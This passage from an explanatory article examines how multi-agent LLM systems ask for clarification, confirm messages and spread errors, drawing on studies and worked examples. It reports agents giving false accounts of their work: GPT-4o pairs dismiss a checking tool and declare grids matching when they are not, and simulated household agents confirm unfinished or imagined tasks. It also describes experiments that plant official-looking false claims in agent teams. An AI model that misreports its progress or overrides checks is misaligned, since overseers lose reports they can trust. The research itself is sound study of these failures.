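The gains depended heavily on which small model AgentAsk used. With Qwen3 4B, imitation alone raised the averages by half a point at most, and reinforcement learning brought nearly all of the improvement. When Lin and colleagues put Llama 3.2 3B through the same two stages, the averages rose by only about 0.3 to 0.6 points.

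It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from asking. The question about the book already contains the correct interpretation, and an agent has to understand the problem fairly well to write it. A clarifier that is better at a task than the agents it serves may be passing them hints in the form of questions. The experiments don't include a comparison with a reviewer that corrects the messages, which would help separate the effect of asking from the effect of the hints.

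None of these tests damaged messages in transit. AgentAsk would probably classify a report that had lost its line about the seal as a data gap. This gap would be easier to repair in one respect, because the worker would still have the missing line, whereas the agent in the palindrome case had never considered empty texts and had to work out an answer. But AgentAsk inspects outgoing messages, so it would miss the loss if the software dropped the line after the inspection. Under the end-to-end principle, the system should check the text that reaches the verifier's context.

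### The case against frequent questions

Failing to ask for clarification can ruin a task, but asking whenever there is any doubt has drawbacks, most obviously delay. A question adds at least two messages, and in a chain every later agent has to wait for them. Protocols can keep the task open through states such as A2A's input-required, and the agent that asked may be able to do other work until the reply comes. This doesn't help when the next step depends on the answer, or when the information will be out of date before the reply arrives.

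Asking too many questions can also do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. The results of Fox and colleagues allow a rough estimate for 1,000 medical notes, assuming that 100 have an omission and that an agent asks about every note it flags. With the general instruction to look for missing information, the agent would ask roughly 326 questions, 286 of them about complete notes, and catch 40 omissions. With the single prompt that has the model list the expected facts first, it would ask roughly 93 questions, 56 of them about complete notes, and catch 37 omissions.

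Suppose that an omission costs €500, that a question costs €50, and that every question about a real omission gets it repaired. The first approach prevents losses of €20,000 and spends €16,300 on questions, for a net gain of €3,700. The second prevents €18,500 and spends €4,650, for a net gain of €13,850. If a question costs only €1, the first approach, which asks more questions, has a slightly higher net gain. Frequent questions are thus reasonable when a question costs far less than a mistake, which will often be true of agents that can answer each other in seconds. Choosing the right questions matters more when each one holds up a person or a long chain of agents.

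Questions can also lead to more questions. Two agents may keep asking each other to explain, or a receiver may find something new to query in every answer. Software can stop such a loop by limiting the number of questions, but then the agent needs a rule for what to do if it reaches the limit and still lacks the information it needs. In the refund case, it could leave the order for a member of staff.

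Lin and colleagues have some evidence that it helps to train agents to limit their questions. When they retrained AgentAsk without the penalty for asking questions in quick succession, accuracy was lower in all 15 combinations of framework and test, and running time was longer in nearly all of them. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, while the added running time grew from 3% to 18%. They don't explain why accuracy fell. Perhaps a question can lead an agent to reconsider a sound message and make it worse.

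Clarification is hardest when the sender doesn't know the answer either. The worker may never have looked at the seal, or its model may have hit a length limit before it wrote that line. Asking then wastes time or, worse, leads the worker to guess based on what it expects and report the guess as an answer. It therefore helps to allow "unknown" as a reply and to check the source where possible. The worker can reread the shop's log, or the verifier can skip the question and read the log itself if it has access. If neither is possible, the verifier has to choose between guessing and refusing to act.

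### When information is not the problem

Asking for clarification also helps less if agents don't use the answers well. Yao, Zou and Hawkins studied this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), using a negotiation game in which every message arrived intact.

Two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply. Each has a budget and private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They can send up to five messages each before buying at the same time. If their combined order for a resource exceeds the supply, neither gets any points for that round. A game lasts four rounds. In some games, both agents can complete their best projects without competing for resources, while in others their best combined score is only half of what they would earn in total if each had the supply to itself.

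The researchers ran 720 games using every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They also made three comparisons to find out what limited the agents' performance.

The first, the *oracle* condition, rules out scenarios that are simply too hard. Yao and colleagues kept only those that each model had solved alone, at the first attempt, with full information about both sides. (One success doesn't mean that a model would always succeed, so some ordinary errors of reasoning may remain.) In the no-talk condition, the agents had to buy without exchanging messages. This shows how much the conversation contributed. The figures give the points that the pairs earned as a share of the highest joint total possible:

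| How well the agents' goals fit together | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong conflict | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Some conflict | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| No conflict | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Exchanging messages helped the agents a great deal. Even with messages, they reached the best joint result in only 33.0% of rounds with strong conflict and 70.2% of rounds with no conflict. The figures without messages come from far fewer games, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

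The agents often decided how to divide resources before learning enough about each other's needs. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other how much of a resource to take, typically in its first message, when neither knew the other's projects. In the first round of games with unchanging projects, the other agent followed such proposals exactly in about a fifth of cases. Agents also tended to split a resource equally instead of asking which units the other needed.

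In the *full-transparency* condition, Yao and colleagues gave both agents a complete description of each other's projects before the conversation began. That is more than any clarification request could have obtained. They tested this with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 120 games:

| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the agents ordered too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
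| Share of the possible points earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Poor but valid purchases repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds in which the agents misjudged each other's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Small differences in the last two rows mean little, because those rows rely on labels from a language model whose agreement with human labels was mostly moderate. The fall from 37.5% to 1.0% is large, however. Revealing the projects removed nearly all the misunderstandings about what the other side wanted. The agents also collided less often and earned more, but they didn't reach the best result more often.

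One reason is that they more often stopped looking for it. When the agents knew everything from the start, they agreed on a plan early and often kept to it even when a better one was available. Across the main experiment, too, pairs with unchanged projects repeated only 0.6% of the purchases that had exceeded the supply, but 29.2% of the valid purchases that fell short of the best joint result. The likely reason is that a round without points made it clear that something had gone wrong, as a marked gap in a message does, while a mediocre result, like an unmarked gap, was easier to accept.

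The pair in this test may not be typical. Yao and colleagues say they chose it as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, but in their results Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, earning 63.8% of the possible points compared with 74.0% for the tested pair. A weaker pair might have gained more from full information. In a small trial of 12 games, the researchers also revealed how the other agent's rewards worked, and the share of rounds with the best result rose to 64.6%. Missing information may therefore explain some of the remaining gap, though 12 games are too few to tell.

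Broken agreements were a separate problem, and transparency barely changed how often they occurred. The agents exchanged the right information and agreed on how to divide the resources, but then didn't follow the plan. In some rounds, the agent that had proposed the division worked out its purchase from scratch without referring to its proposal. In others, it remembered the plan but switched to a purchase that promised it more points. The language model that labelled the rounds found a broken agreement in 41.7% of those where the agents had ordered too much.

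## What an agent's confirmation shows

The agents in the negotiation game sometimes agreed on a plan and then did something else. An agent's "confirmed" can also be weak evidence before anyone has to act on it, because the word has several meanings and the receiving agent often can't tell which one applies.

### Four meanings of "confirmed"

If the verifier answers the worker's report on order 4127 with "confirmed", the reply may mean that the report arrived, that software could parse it, that the verifier understood it as the worker intended, or that its content is true.

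In the earlier example, a length limit cut off the structured report before the seal field. The receiving software may automatically acknowledge that the report arrived, even though the parser is about to reject it. After a repair program adds the missing bracket, the report parses, but the verifier takes the missing field to mean that the product has no seal, when the worker meant to report a broken one. If the verifier asks and the worker answers "broken", the verifier understands the report as intended. The report may still be false, because someone in the warehouse may have entered another parcel's seal under this order number.

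"Confirmed" can mean that a message arrived, that it parsed, that the recipient understood it, or that it is true. Network software can check the first and a parser the second. To check understanding, the two agents have to compare their interpretations. To check truth, an agent has to look again at what the message describes or at a separate record of it. A language model may write "confirmed" without doing any of this, since the word is a likely continuation of a message that asks for confirmation. A protocol can at least use a different reply for each meaning.

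### The two generals

Even for arrival, the weakest of the four, there is a limit to what two agents can establish by confirming. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain it with a well-known puzzle about two generals on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. It has four premises:

1. The generals win if they attack simultaneously, and a general who attacks alone loses.
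2. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him.
3. They have no plan in advance, so without any message neither attacks.
4. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him on any trip.

General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So B needs an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

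A cleverer exchange doesn't help either. Halpern and Moses prove this by counting the messages delivered before the attack. Zero messages are not enough, by the third premise. Assume that *k* messages are not enough but that some scheme works with *k* + 1. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the scheme guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no finite number is enough. This holds even when every message arrives, because the generals still have to allow for a loss.

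The generals lack *common knowledge* of the attack, which would mean that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that messages can't create common knowledge when delivery isn't guaranteed.

A single acknowledgement is enough for most messages between agents. A worker can delete its copy of the report, for example, once the recipient confirms that the report arrived. One acknowledgement isn't enough when two agents must either both act or both refrain. Suppose one of the shop's agents refunds a customer while another cancels the replacement parcel. If only the first acts, the customer gets both the money and the goods, and if only the second acts, the customer gets neither. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of coordination that many practical systems can achieve, such as a guarantee that both agents will eventually act.

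### Making disagreement unlikely

In practice, designers can accept a small risk of disagreement and use repetition to reduce it. Suppose a channel loses each message with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The agents could exchange a chain of acknowledgements, with each agent acting only if it has received every message it was due. Or the first agent could send several copies of its message and act in any case, while the second acts if at least one copy arrives. This is the chance that only one of them acts:

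| Messages sent | Chain of acknowledgements | Copies of one message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.0001% |

A longer chain of acknowledgements barely reduces the chance that the agents disagree. They still disagree whenever the last message is lost after all the others have arrived, and the small improvement comes from cases where an earlier loss stops both agents. If the sender transmits several copies of a message instead, the agents disagree only when every copy is lost. Acknowledgements are still useful alongside copies, because the sender can stop repeating the message once it receives one.

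The right number of copies to send depends on the cost of a mistake. If a mismatch costs the shop €84.50, the expected loss with three copies is about 8 cents, so a fourth is not worth sending if it costs more than that.

The 10% is the weak point in this calculation. Halpern (2003), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, notes that real messages often fail because of congestion, whose probability is extremely difficult to determine. Congestion can also delay or destroy all the copies if the agent sends them together, so spacing them out is safer. The copies should also carry the same identifier, or the receiver may make the same payment several times.

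Repetition improves only the chance of arrival. If the worker's report lacks the seal when it leaves, so will all six copies.

### Acknowledgement and read-back

A simple acknowledgement doesn't show what the recipient received. If the worker sends €84.50 and the verifier receives €48.50, the verifier's "confirmed" looks the same as if the amount had arrived correctly. In a *read-back*, the verifier restates what it received, so its reply would include "paid €48.50", which the worker could compare with its own copy. If the message has named fields, a program can make this comparison.

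A correct read-back doesn't prove that the receiver understood the message, because a language model can copy a line without interpreting it correctly. The verifier may repeat "Amount: €84.50" and still interpret it as the amount the shop has already refunded, when the worker meant the price. The verifier would reveal more by stating what follows from the line, for example "The customer has already had €84.50 back, so we owe nothing." The worker could then spot the misreading.

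Omissions are also hard to catch with a read-back. If the report loses its line about the seal, the verifier's read-back will lack it too, and everything else in it will be correct. The worker then has to notice that something is missing, which the models that judged medical notes often failed to do. If the worker misread the shop's log in the first place, the two agents will agree on the wrong amount. Rechecking the log would catch that mistake, but not an error in the log itself.

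In air traffic control, a pilot repeats the controller's instruction, and the controller listens to this read-back for mistakes. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) summarises research on how often read-backs go wrong. Studies of airport towers from the 1990s found errors in at most 1% of read-backs, and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of the controllers who handle traffic around airports found errors in 6%, with 92% uncorrected. Differences in method may explain much of the gap, but in both cases controllers let many wrong read-backs of their own instructions pass.

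Few of these errors ended in an incident. Chen and colleagues estimate that one in 163,000 uncorrected errors led to a runway incursion, where an aircraft is on a runway without permission. Sometimes the pilot had understood the instruction and only misspoke. Controllers also watch the aircraft, which gives them a check that doesn't depend on the pilot's words.

Partial read-backs are far more common than wrong ones. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 51 hours of radio traffic between controllers and aircraft en route. Pilots left something out in 67.4% of their responses and got something wrong, such as swapping digits, in 4.0%. Both problems were more common when instructions covered more topics. Some pilots answered only with their call sign and "roger", which Prinzo and colleagues say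 may leave the controller unsure whether the pilot has understood.

But many omissions don't matter. In one exchange that Chen and colleagues describe, the pilot didn't repeat an instruction to turn right, and the controller let it pass, possibly because the rest of the route made the turn obvious. Software that raised an alarm at every difference would interrupt constantly. Software that compares agents' messages has the same problem if the messages are in ordinary language, so it needs a way to identify the details that the next decision depends on. The human error rates are probably too pessimistic for fixed fields, since a program that compares two amounts doesn't get distracted.

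### Two agents that overruled a checking tool

Confirmation can also fail when every message arrives intact. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. Both agents in each pair used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had up to 30 turns. The pairs played each puzzle 100 times and solved 60.5% of these games overall.

| Puzzle | What the agents see and do | Solved |
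|---|---|---|
| Scene comparison | Each sees a version of the same scene with two objects removed, and together they have to find all four differences | 80% |
| Grid coordination | Both see the same grid of nine squares and have to reproduce a pattern, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% |
| Map task | One sees the map and gives directions, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
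| Tangram reference | One describes a sequence of four abstract shapes, and the other has to reproduce it | 34% |

In one grid game, the checking tool reported that one difference remained, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the discrepancy on an error in the tool. They understood each other, but what they confirmed was false. The second agent's agreement added little evidence, because both agents ran on GPT-4o and looked at the same grid. The tool was the only check that didn't depend on how GPT-4o read the picture.

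Hernandez and Wilson present this game as an illustration and don't count how often the same thing happened. They do give figures for a broader category. GPT-4o listed the errors in all 400 conversations, 1,621 in total, and software grouped them by similarity into six kinds:

| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Verification | 34.7% |
| Failure to use feedback | 21.2% |
| Vague or redundant communication | 17.4% |
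| Poor tracking of progress | 15.1% |
| Faulty spatial reasoning | 6.0% |
| Misread images | 5.6% |

"Verification" includes declaring a task finished too early, blaming a mistake on the wrong thing, and losing track of the current state, so the 34.7% figure is not a rate of false confirmations. The figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgement of conversations between agents that used GPT-4o.

Verification errors appeared in 89.3% of the successful conversations but only 70.3% of the failed ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may have checked their work more often, giving them more chances to make these errors. The type of puzzle probably matters too, since verification errors were most common in the grid and scene puzzles, which the agents solved most often. When the researchers accounted for the puzzle and the other kinds of error, verification errors were instead associated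 with failure. Failure to use feedback was much more clearly associated with failure, appearing in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones.

The researchers then added instructions meant to prevent all six kinds of error. These included trusting tool results over intuition and confirming shared understanding before going on. In 200 new conversations, the average success rate rose to 70.5%. The rate rose on all four puzzles, but no single puzzle's increase was large enough to rule out chance. Because the agents got all the instructions together, the experiment can't show whether the advice about tools or confirmation made the difference.

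### Two agents that confirmed unfinished work

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested whether conversation helps two agents do household tasks in a simulator. One agent controlled a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. They started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen or what the other had told it. Only the humanoid could do things such as clean objects or switch them on.

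With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, silent pairs completed 70.6% of tasks. Pairs that could send messages completed 52.9% if a message took up a turn, and 41.2% if messages were free. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also did worse than in silence when messages took up a turn, by 36.8 and 5.0 percentage points respectively. The paper reports 80 episodes for the Sonnet comparison, but 70.6% and 52.9% of 80 are not whole numbers (the rates would fit 51 episodes), so it is unclear how many episodes these rates cover.

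Talking did harm partly through false confirmation. In several episodes where sending a message used a turn, one agent reported that a phase of the task was complete, although the task was unfinished. The other agent confirmed the report, both stopped planning, and the episode ended. In versions of the same episodes without messages, the agents kept working and finished the remaining steps.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't say how many episodes "several" means, so this pattern may explain much or little of the lower success rate. When messages took up a turn, the share of individual goals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved fell from 75.5% to 71.6%, much less than the share of tasks it completed in full. Pairs that stop shortly before the end would produce this result, but so would other problems. The researchers mainly blame messages about objects that neither agent had seen. Such objects made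 up about two thirds of all those mentioned by identifier.

The paper reproduces one false confirmation in detail, from a run with free messages. The agents had to take a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put everything on a chair in the dining room. The robot immediately and falsely reported that it had moved the kettle. At the same step, the humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle in the kitchen, but then confirmed that the kettle phase was complete. When the robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid "corrected" it. The robot accepted the correction, which repeated its own false claim but looked like support from another agent.

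Later the humanoid reported fetching the kettle from the entryway and placing it on a chair, although the simulator recorded no kettle at any step. This run used up its budget without achieving any of its goals, whereas the silent pair had achieved 83% of them.

A confirmation worked much better in another episode, where the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to a shelf. The robot said it would place the pineapple first and asked the humanoid to wait for a status update before starting the second phase. The humanoid replied that it would wait for the update with the pineapple's position and further instructions. The pair achieved all its goals, while the silent pair achieved a third of them. The humanoid was repeating back a request about its own next step, which it could confirm without looking at anything, whereas it would have had to go to the entryway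 to confirm that the kettle was there.

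## How errors spread and come to look confirmed

The false report about the kettle passed between only two agents. In larger teams, information often goes through a chain in which each agent reads a message, does some work and writes a new one. Each rewrite can lose a detail, but it also gives an agent a chance to notice a mistake.

### Losses along a chain

Suppose each handoff independently preserves each detail, such as the broken seal, with probability 0.95. After ten handoffs, a detail survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The refund decision needs four details (the amount, the two dates and the seal), and all four survive with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13.

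Agents may also restore a detail that an earlier agent lost, for example by rereading the shop's log. If an agent that receives the report without the detail restores it 20% of the time, losses and repairs eventually balance, and about 80% of reports contain the detail however long the chain gets.

| Handoffs | One detail survives | All four survive | One detail present, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
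| 3 | 86% | 54% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% | 81% |
| 20 | 36% | 2% | 80% |

Real handoffs are unlikely to be independent, because agents that use the same model and similar instructions will tend to drop the same kinds of detail. Suppose half of all details always survive and the other half survive each handoff 90% of the time. The average at the first handoff is still 95%. After ten handoffs, 67% of all details survive, compared with 60% if handoffs were independent, but only 35% of the vulnerable ones do. If every agent treats packaging as minor, the seal will be among the vulnerable details.

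Agents can also build on an error. Once the verifier has passed on €48.50 instead of €84.50, other agents may use the wrong amount to calculate the refund, write to the customer and update the accounts. Correcting the original report afterwards doesn't correct the refund, the message or the accounts.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one of five agents a random codeword unrelated to any task. They let the agents exchange messages for five rounds and counted how many agents' outputs contained an exact copy of the codeword. They ran 20 trials for each topology (the pattern of who sends messages to whom).

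In a one-way chain, 92% of agents had the codeword at the end. This was 82% in a chain with a few links in the other direction, 98% when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 100% when all messages went through one central agent. Small differences mean little with so few trials. A conspicuous codeword is probably easier to copy than two words about a seal in the middle of a report. But a report can keep its meaning when reworded, and this experiment would have counted rewording as a loss.

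### Damaged messages and false statements

The codeword test measures whether content arrives intact. Most research on how errors spread instead starts with a false statement that a model made up or a researcher planted, and that does arrive intact.

The results Jia and colleagues got by planting false facts also apply to corrupted messages, at least from the second handoff on, because only the first recipient might have seen a sign of damage, such as an odd format.

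When a message is missing a line, agents can pass the omission down the chain, but it leads to a false statement only if one of them fills the gap wrongly.

### When later agents correct mistakes

Chains of agents don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

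The researchers split every answer into single factual claims. They compared the claims with reference facts, had a language model judge them, and combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

They also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next one to see what became of them:

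| What happened at the handoff | Share of tracked claims |
|---|---|
| A false claim became correct | 35.2% |
| A false claim stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| A false claim came closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| A false claim got worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

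Correction was therefore far more common than amplification. Between the first handoff and the second, correction rose from 31.8% to 38.6%, while amplification fell from 8.9% to 5.6%.

The hallucination score improved partly because the agents said less. An agent can lower the score by deleting a doubtful claim, but it may also delete something true. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could consult retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain but better accuracy (0.815).

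The falling scores could also partly reflect the order of the models. The main experiment must have used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third throughout, because GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the average for third agents. In a separate comparison of all six possible orders, chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. Even these higher scores are well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged as first agent, so working from earlier answers probably lowered the scores too.

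These percentages are for mistakes the models made on their own. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains with planted errors and chains of five or seven agents, but report no separate results for them.

The conditions made errors easier to correct. Every agent could see the original prompt, and the third could also see the first agent's answer, including any detail the second had dropped. Training had also given the models a good deal of information about DNA. It gives agents that handle refunds no information about a particular parcel, so they could correct an error about one only by using the shop's records.

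### How a guess loses its label

Suppose the report on order 4127 reaches the verifier without its line about the seal. The verifier fills the gap and writes, "The parcel was presumably unopened, so the return qualifies." Another agent shortens this in the case file to "Returned unopened on 21 March." The decider reads both and concludes that two sources confirm the parcel was unopened.

No agent has looked at the seal. The case file repeats the verifier's guess without the word "presumably", so it reads like something the worker observed. Jia and colleagues deliberately removed such hedges in their tests, but an ordinary summary can also drop them. If the decision goes into the shop's records, an agent that handles the customer's next return may find it and treat it as a third source.

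A false claim can spread without any agent repeating it. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. For example, "Refund €84.50 in full" doesn't mention the seal but depends on the claim that the item is unopened. A program that searched later messages for the word "unopened" would miss this.

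Other agents may also approve the conclusion without examining what it depends on. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from digital forensics, in which language models received an examiner's interpretation of when someone had last opened certain files. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although it relied on an unsupported assumption about Windows 10 and they had the knowledge to object.

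### What a second confirmation is worth

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a source that doesn't depend on the original source. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one checker accepts the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

If a second checker with the same error rates examines the evidence separately and also accepts the claim, the calculation becomes 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²), which is 95%. If the second checker merely copies the first, its acceptance adds nothing and the probability stays at 82%. In practice, an agent might sometimes copy and sometimes check:

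| Acceptances received | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 33% |
| Two, and the second always copies | 82% | 33% |
| Two, and the second copies half the time | 88% | 44% |
| Two, fully independent | 95% | 69% |

A decider that sees two acceptances can't tell which of the last three rows applies. If it always assumes the acceptances are independent, it will be most overconfident about claims that were initially unlikely. It would assign a 69% probability to a claim that started at 10%, when the correct probability might be only 33%.

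Agents that check a report separately can still make the same mistake. If the software dropped the line about the seal from the report on order 4127 before two agents received it, both will be missing that information, however carefully they read. Agents that run on the same model may also fill the gap with the same assumption. Whether their checks are independent therefore depends on where the evidence came from as well as on whether the agents talked to each other.

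### Whether debate removes a falsehood

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Becker and colleagues tested whether debate among honest agents gets rid of a false statement. They gave none, one, two or all of three agents a passage that supported a wrong answer, without warning them that it might be false. The passage arrived intact. The agents used one of three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7 Flash or GPT-OSS 120B) and debated for up to five turns. The questions concerned common sense, facts and moral judgement.

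The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model. They included the false passage in as many of those attempts as there were misinformed agents in the debate. This comparison matters because a debate with one misinformed agent may look robust only because the other two outnumber it.

When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote. On the moral questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debating agents voted at the end. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded another agent during debate, whereas in the simple vote the others outvoted it.

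Debate did help when two or all three agents had read the false passage. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, it beat the simple vote by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end, and by up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. With Llama, debate helped in fewer cases and did worse than the simple vote on common sense. Still, when all three agents had read the passage, debate was 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that hadn't read it.

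Whether agents can correct a garbled message by voting depends on where the damage happens. If one of three links corrupts the worker's report, the other two agents have the correct amount and can outvote the third. If the report is already wrong when the worker's software sends it, all three agents receive the same error, and their agreement is no evidence that the amount is right.

False answers spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often. Agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other agent they disagreed with. Its answer also prevailed more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

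On the common-sense questions, true information spread better than false information. One agent with a passage supporting the right answer produced 48% to 81% of the improvement that three such agents did, while one misinformed agent caused 25% to 28% of the harm that three did. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where GLM-4.7 showed no difference. This fits the idea that agents can recognise a better answer when they can reason about it.

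In debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the agents that started with the wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the other agents.

Accidental errors would probably do less harm than these passages. Llama wrote them, and Becker and colleagues kept only those that the other two models in the debates, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, both judged misleading in the intended way. On the common-sense and moral questions, the passages they kept reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as those they rejected.

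Warning the agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable helped in most set-ups. When all three agents were misinformed, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points when they voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. It did not measurably lower accuracy when the information was true. Adding a reviewer to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy.

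### False consensus in six frameworks

Becker and colleagues' agents all had the same job, but Xie and colleagues studied teams with different roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer. They looked for *false consensus*, which they define as occurring when the share of agents that have adopted a false claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for several rounds.

Their model of how this happens resembles models of an epidemic. Let *s* be the probability that an agent has adopted the claim. In the next round it becomes

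(1 − δ)*s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…]

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the probabilities for the agents whose messages it reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent that has adopted the claim convinces the reader, and δ is the chance that an agent gives the claim up again. If β is 0.3, an undecided agent that hears the claim from one sender adopts it with a probability of 0.30. If it hears the claim from three senders, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. The formula treats the messages as three separate chances to convince the reader, even if all three senders got the claim from the same place. That may describe how a model reacts to repetition, but the messages contain no more evidence than one would.

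Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from the formula, which is that a small error should grow at first if βρ > δ. The *spectral radius* of the network, ρ, is larger when messages can circulate among more agents. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other, and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four others. It is 0 for a one-way chain because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the warning sign can never appear there. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. An error can reach each agent in a chain in turn without multiplying.

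The researchers' formula closely fit the spread of their codeword, but this is weak evidence for the formula because each fit adjusted two values to only four data points. Their estimates of β were 0.92 in the one-way chain, 0.67 with a central agent and 0.37 when everyone read everyone. This suggests that β depends on the network, although they treat it as a property of the agents that doesn't. Repeating a meaningless codeword is also different from believing a false claim.

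Their tests with actual false claims don't depend on the formula. They used six popular frameworks, with three or four agents per team, and put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. In LangChain, which ran the agents as a fixed chain, 89% did on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

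In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks with a central agent, an error in the central agent's instructions reached the whole team. When the error started with a worker, on average only 16% of agents adopted it in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so in many runs even the worker with the planted error may not have used it. In LangGraph, the central agent decides which worker acts next and may not have called on the worker with the error.

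False claims did much less harm when they were worded plainly than when they were made to look official. Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim into one message and checked whether it affected the team's final result. They tested 18 combinations of framework and task type, and the claim affected at most 12% of runs in all but one of them. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 47%. When the researchers worded the claim as an official requirement or a security warning, it affected 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

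The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because one counts agents and the other counts final results, but together they suggest that an error does most harm when it comes from a source that agents don't question. For accidental damage, a corrupted instruction at the start of a job is therefore more worrying than a stray false sentence later on. It is harder to say how harmful a wrong amount would be in the field where the verifier expects an amount. It lacks official wording, but the verifier has less reason to suspect it than an unexpected claim. A guess may also look more authoritative than it should when "confirmed" replaces "presumably".

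Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. As evidence, they counted the rounds of wrong content that built up before a correction. The average rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. A later correction leaves more work to undo, but the count would rise with time in almost any case, so it doesn't show that agents become less willing to accept the correction.

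More capable models might not stop errors from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that large models defer to each other more readily because they give more persuasive reasons. It reports near-total consensus and hardly any correction among large models, and more independence among small ones. Jamshidi and colleagues, by contrast, found frequent corrections among large models, though their agents could check claims against general knowledge.

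### The claim that teams amplify errors 17 times

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in the summary of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

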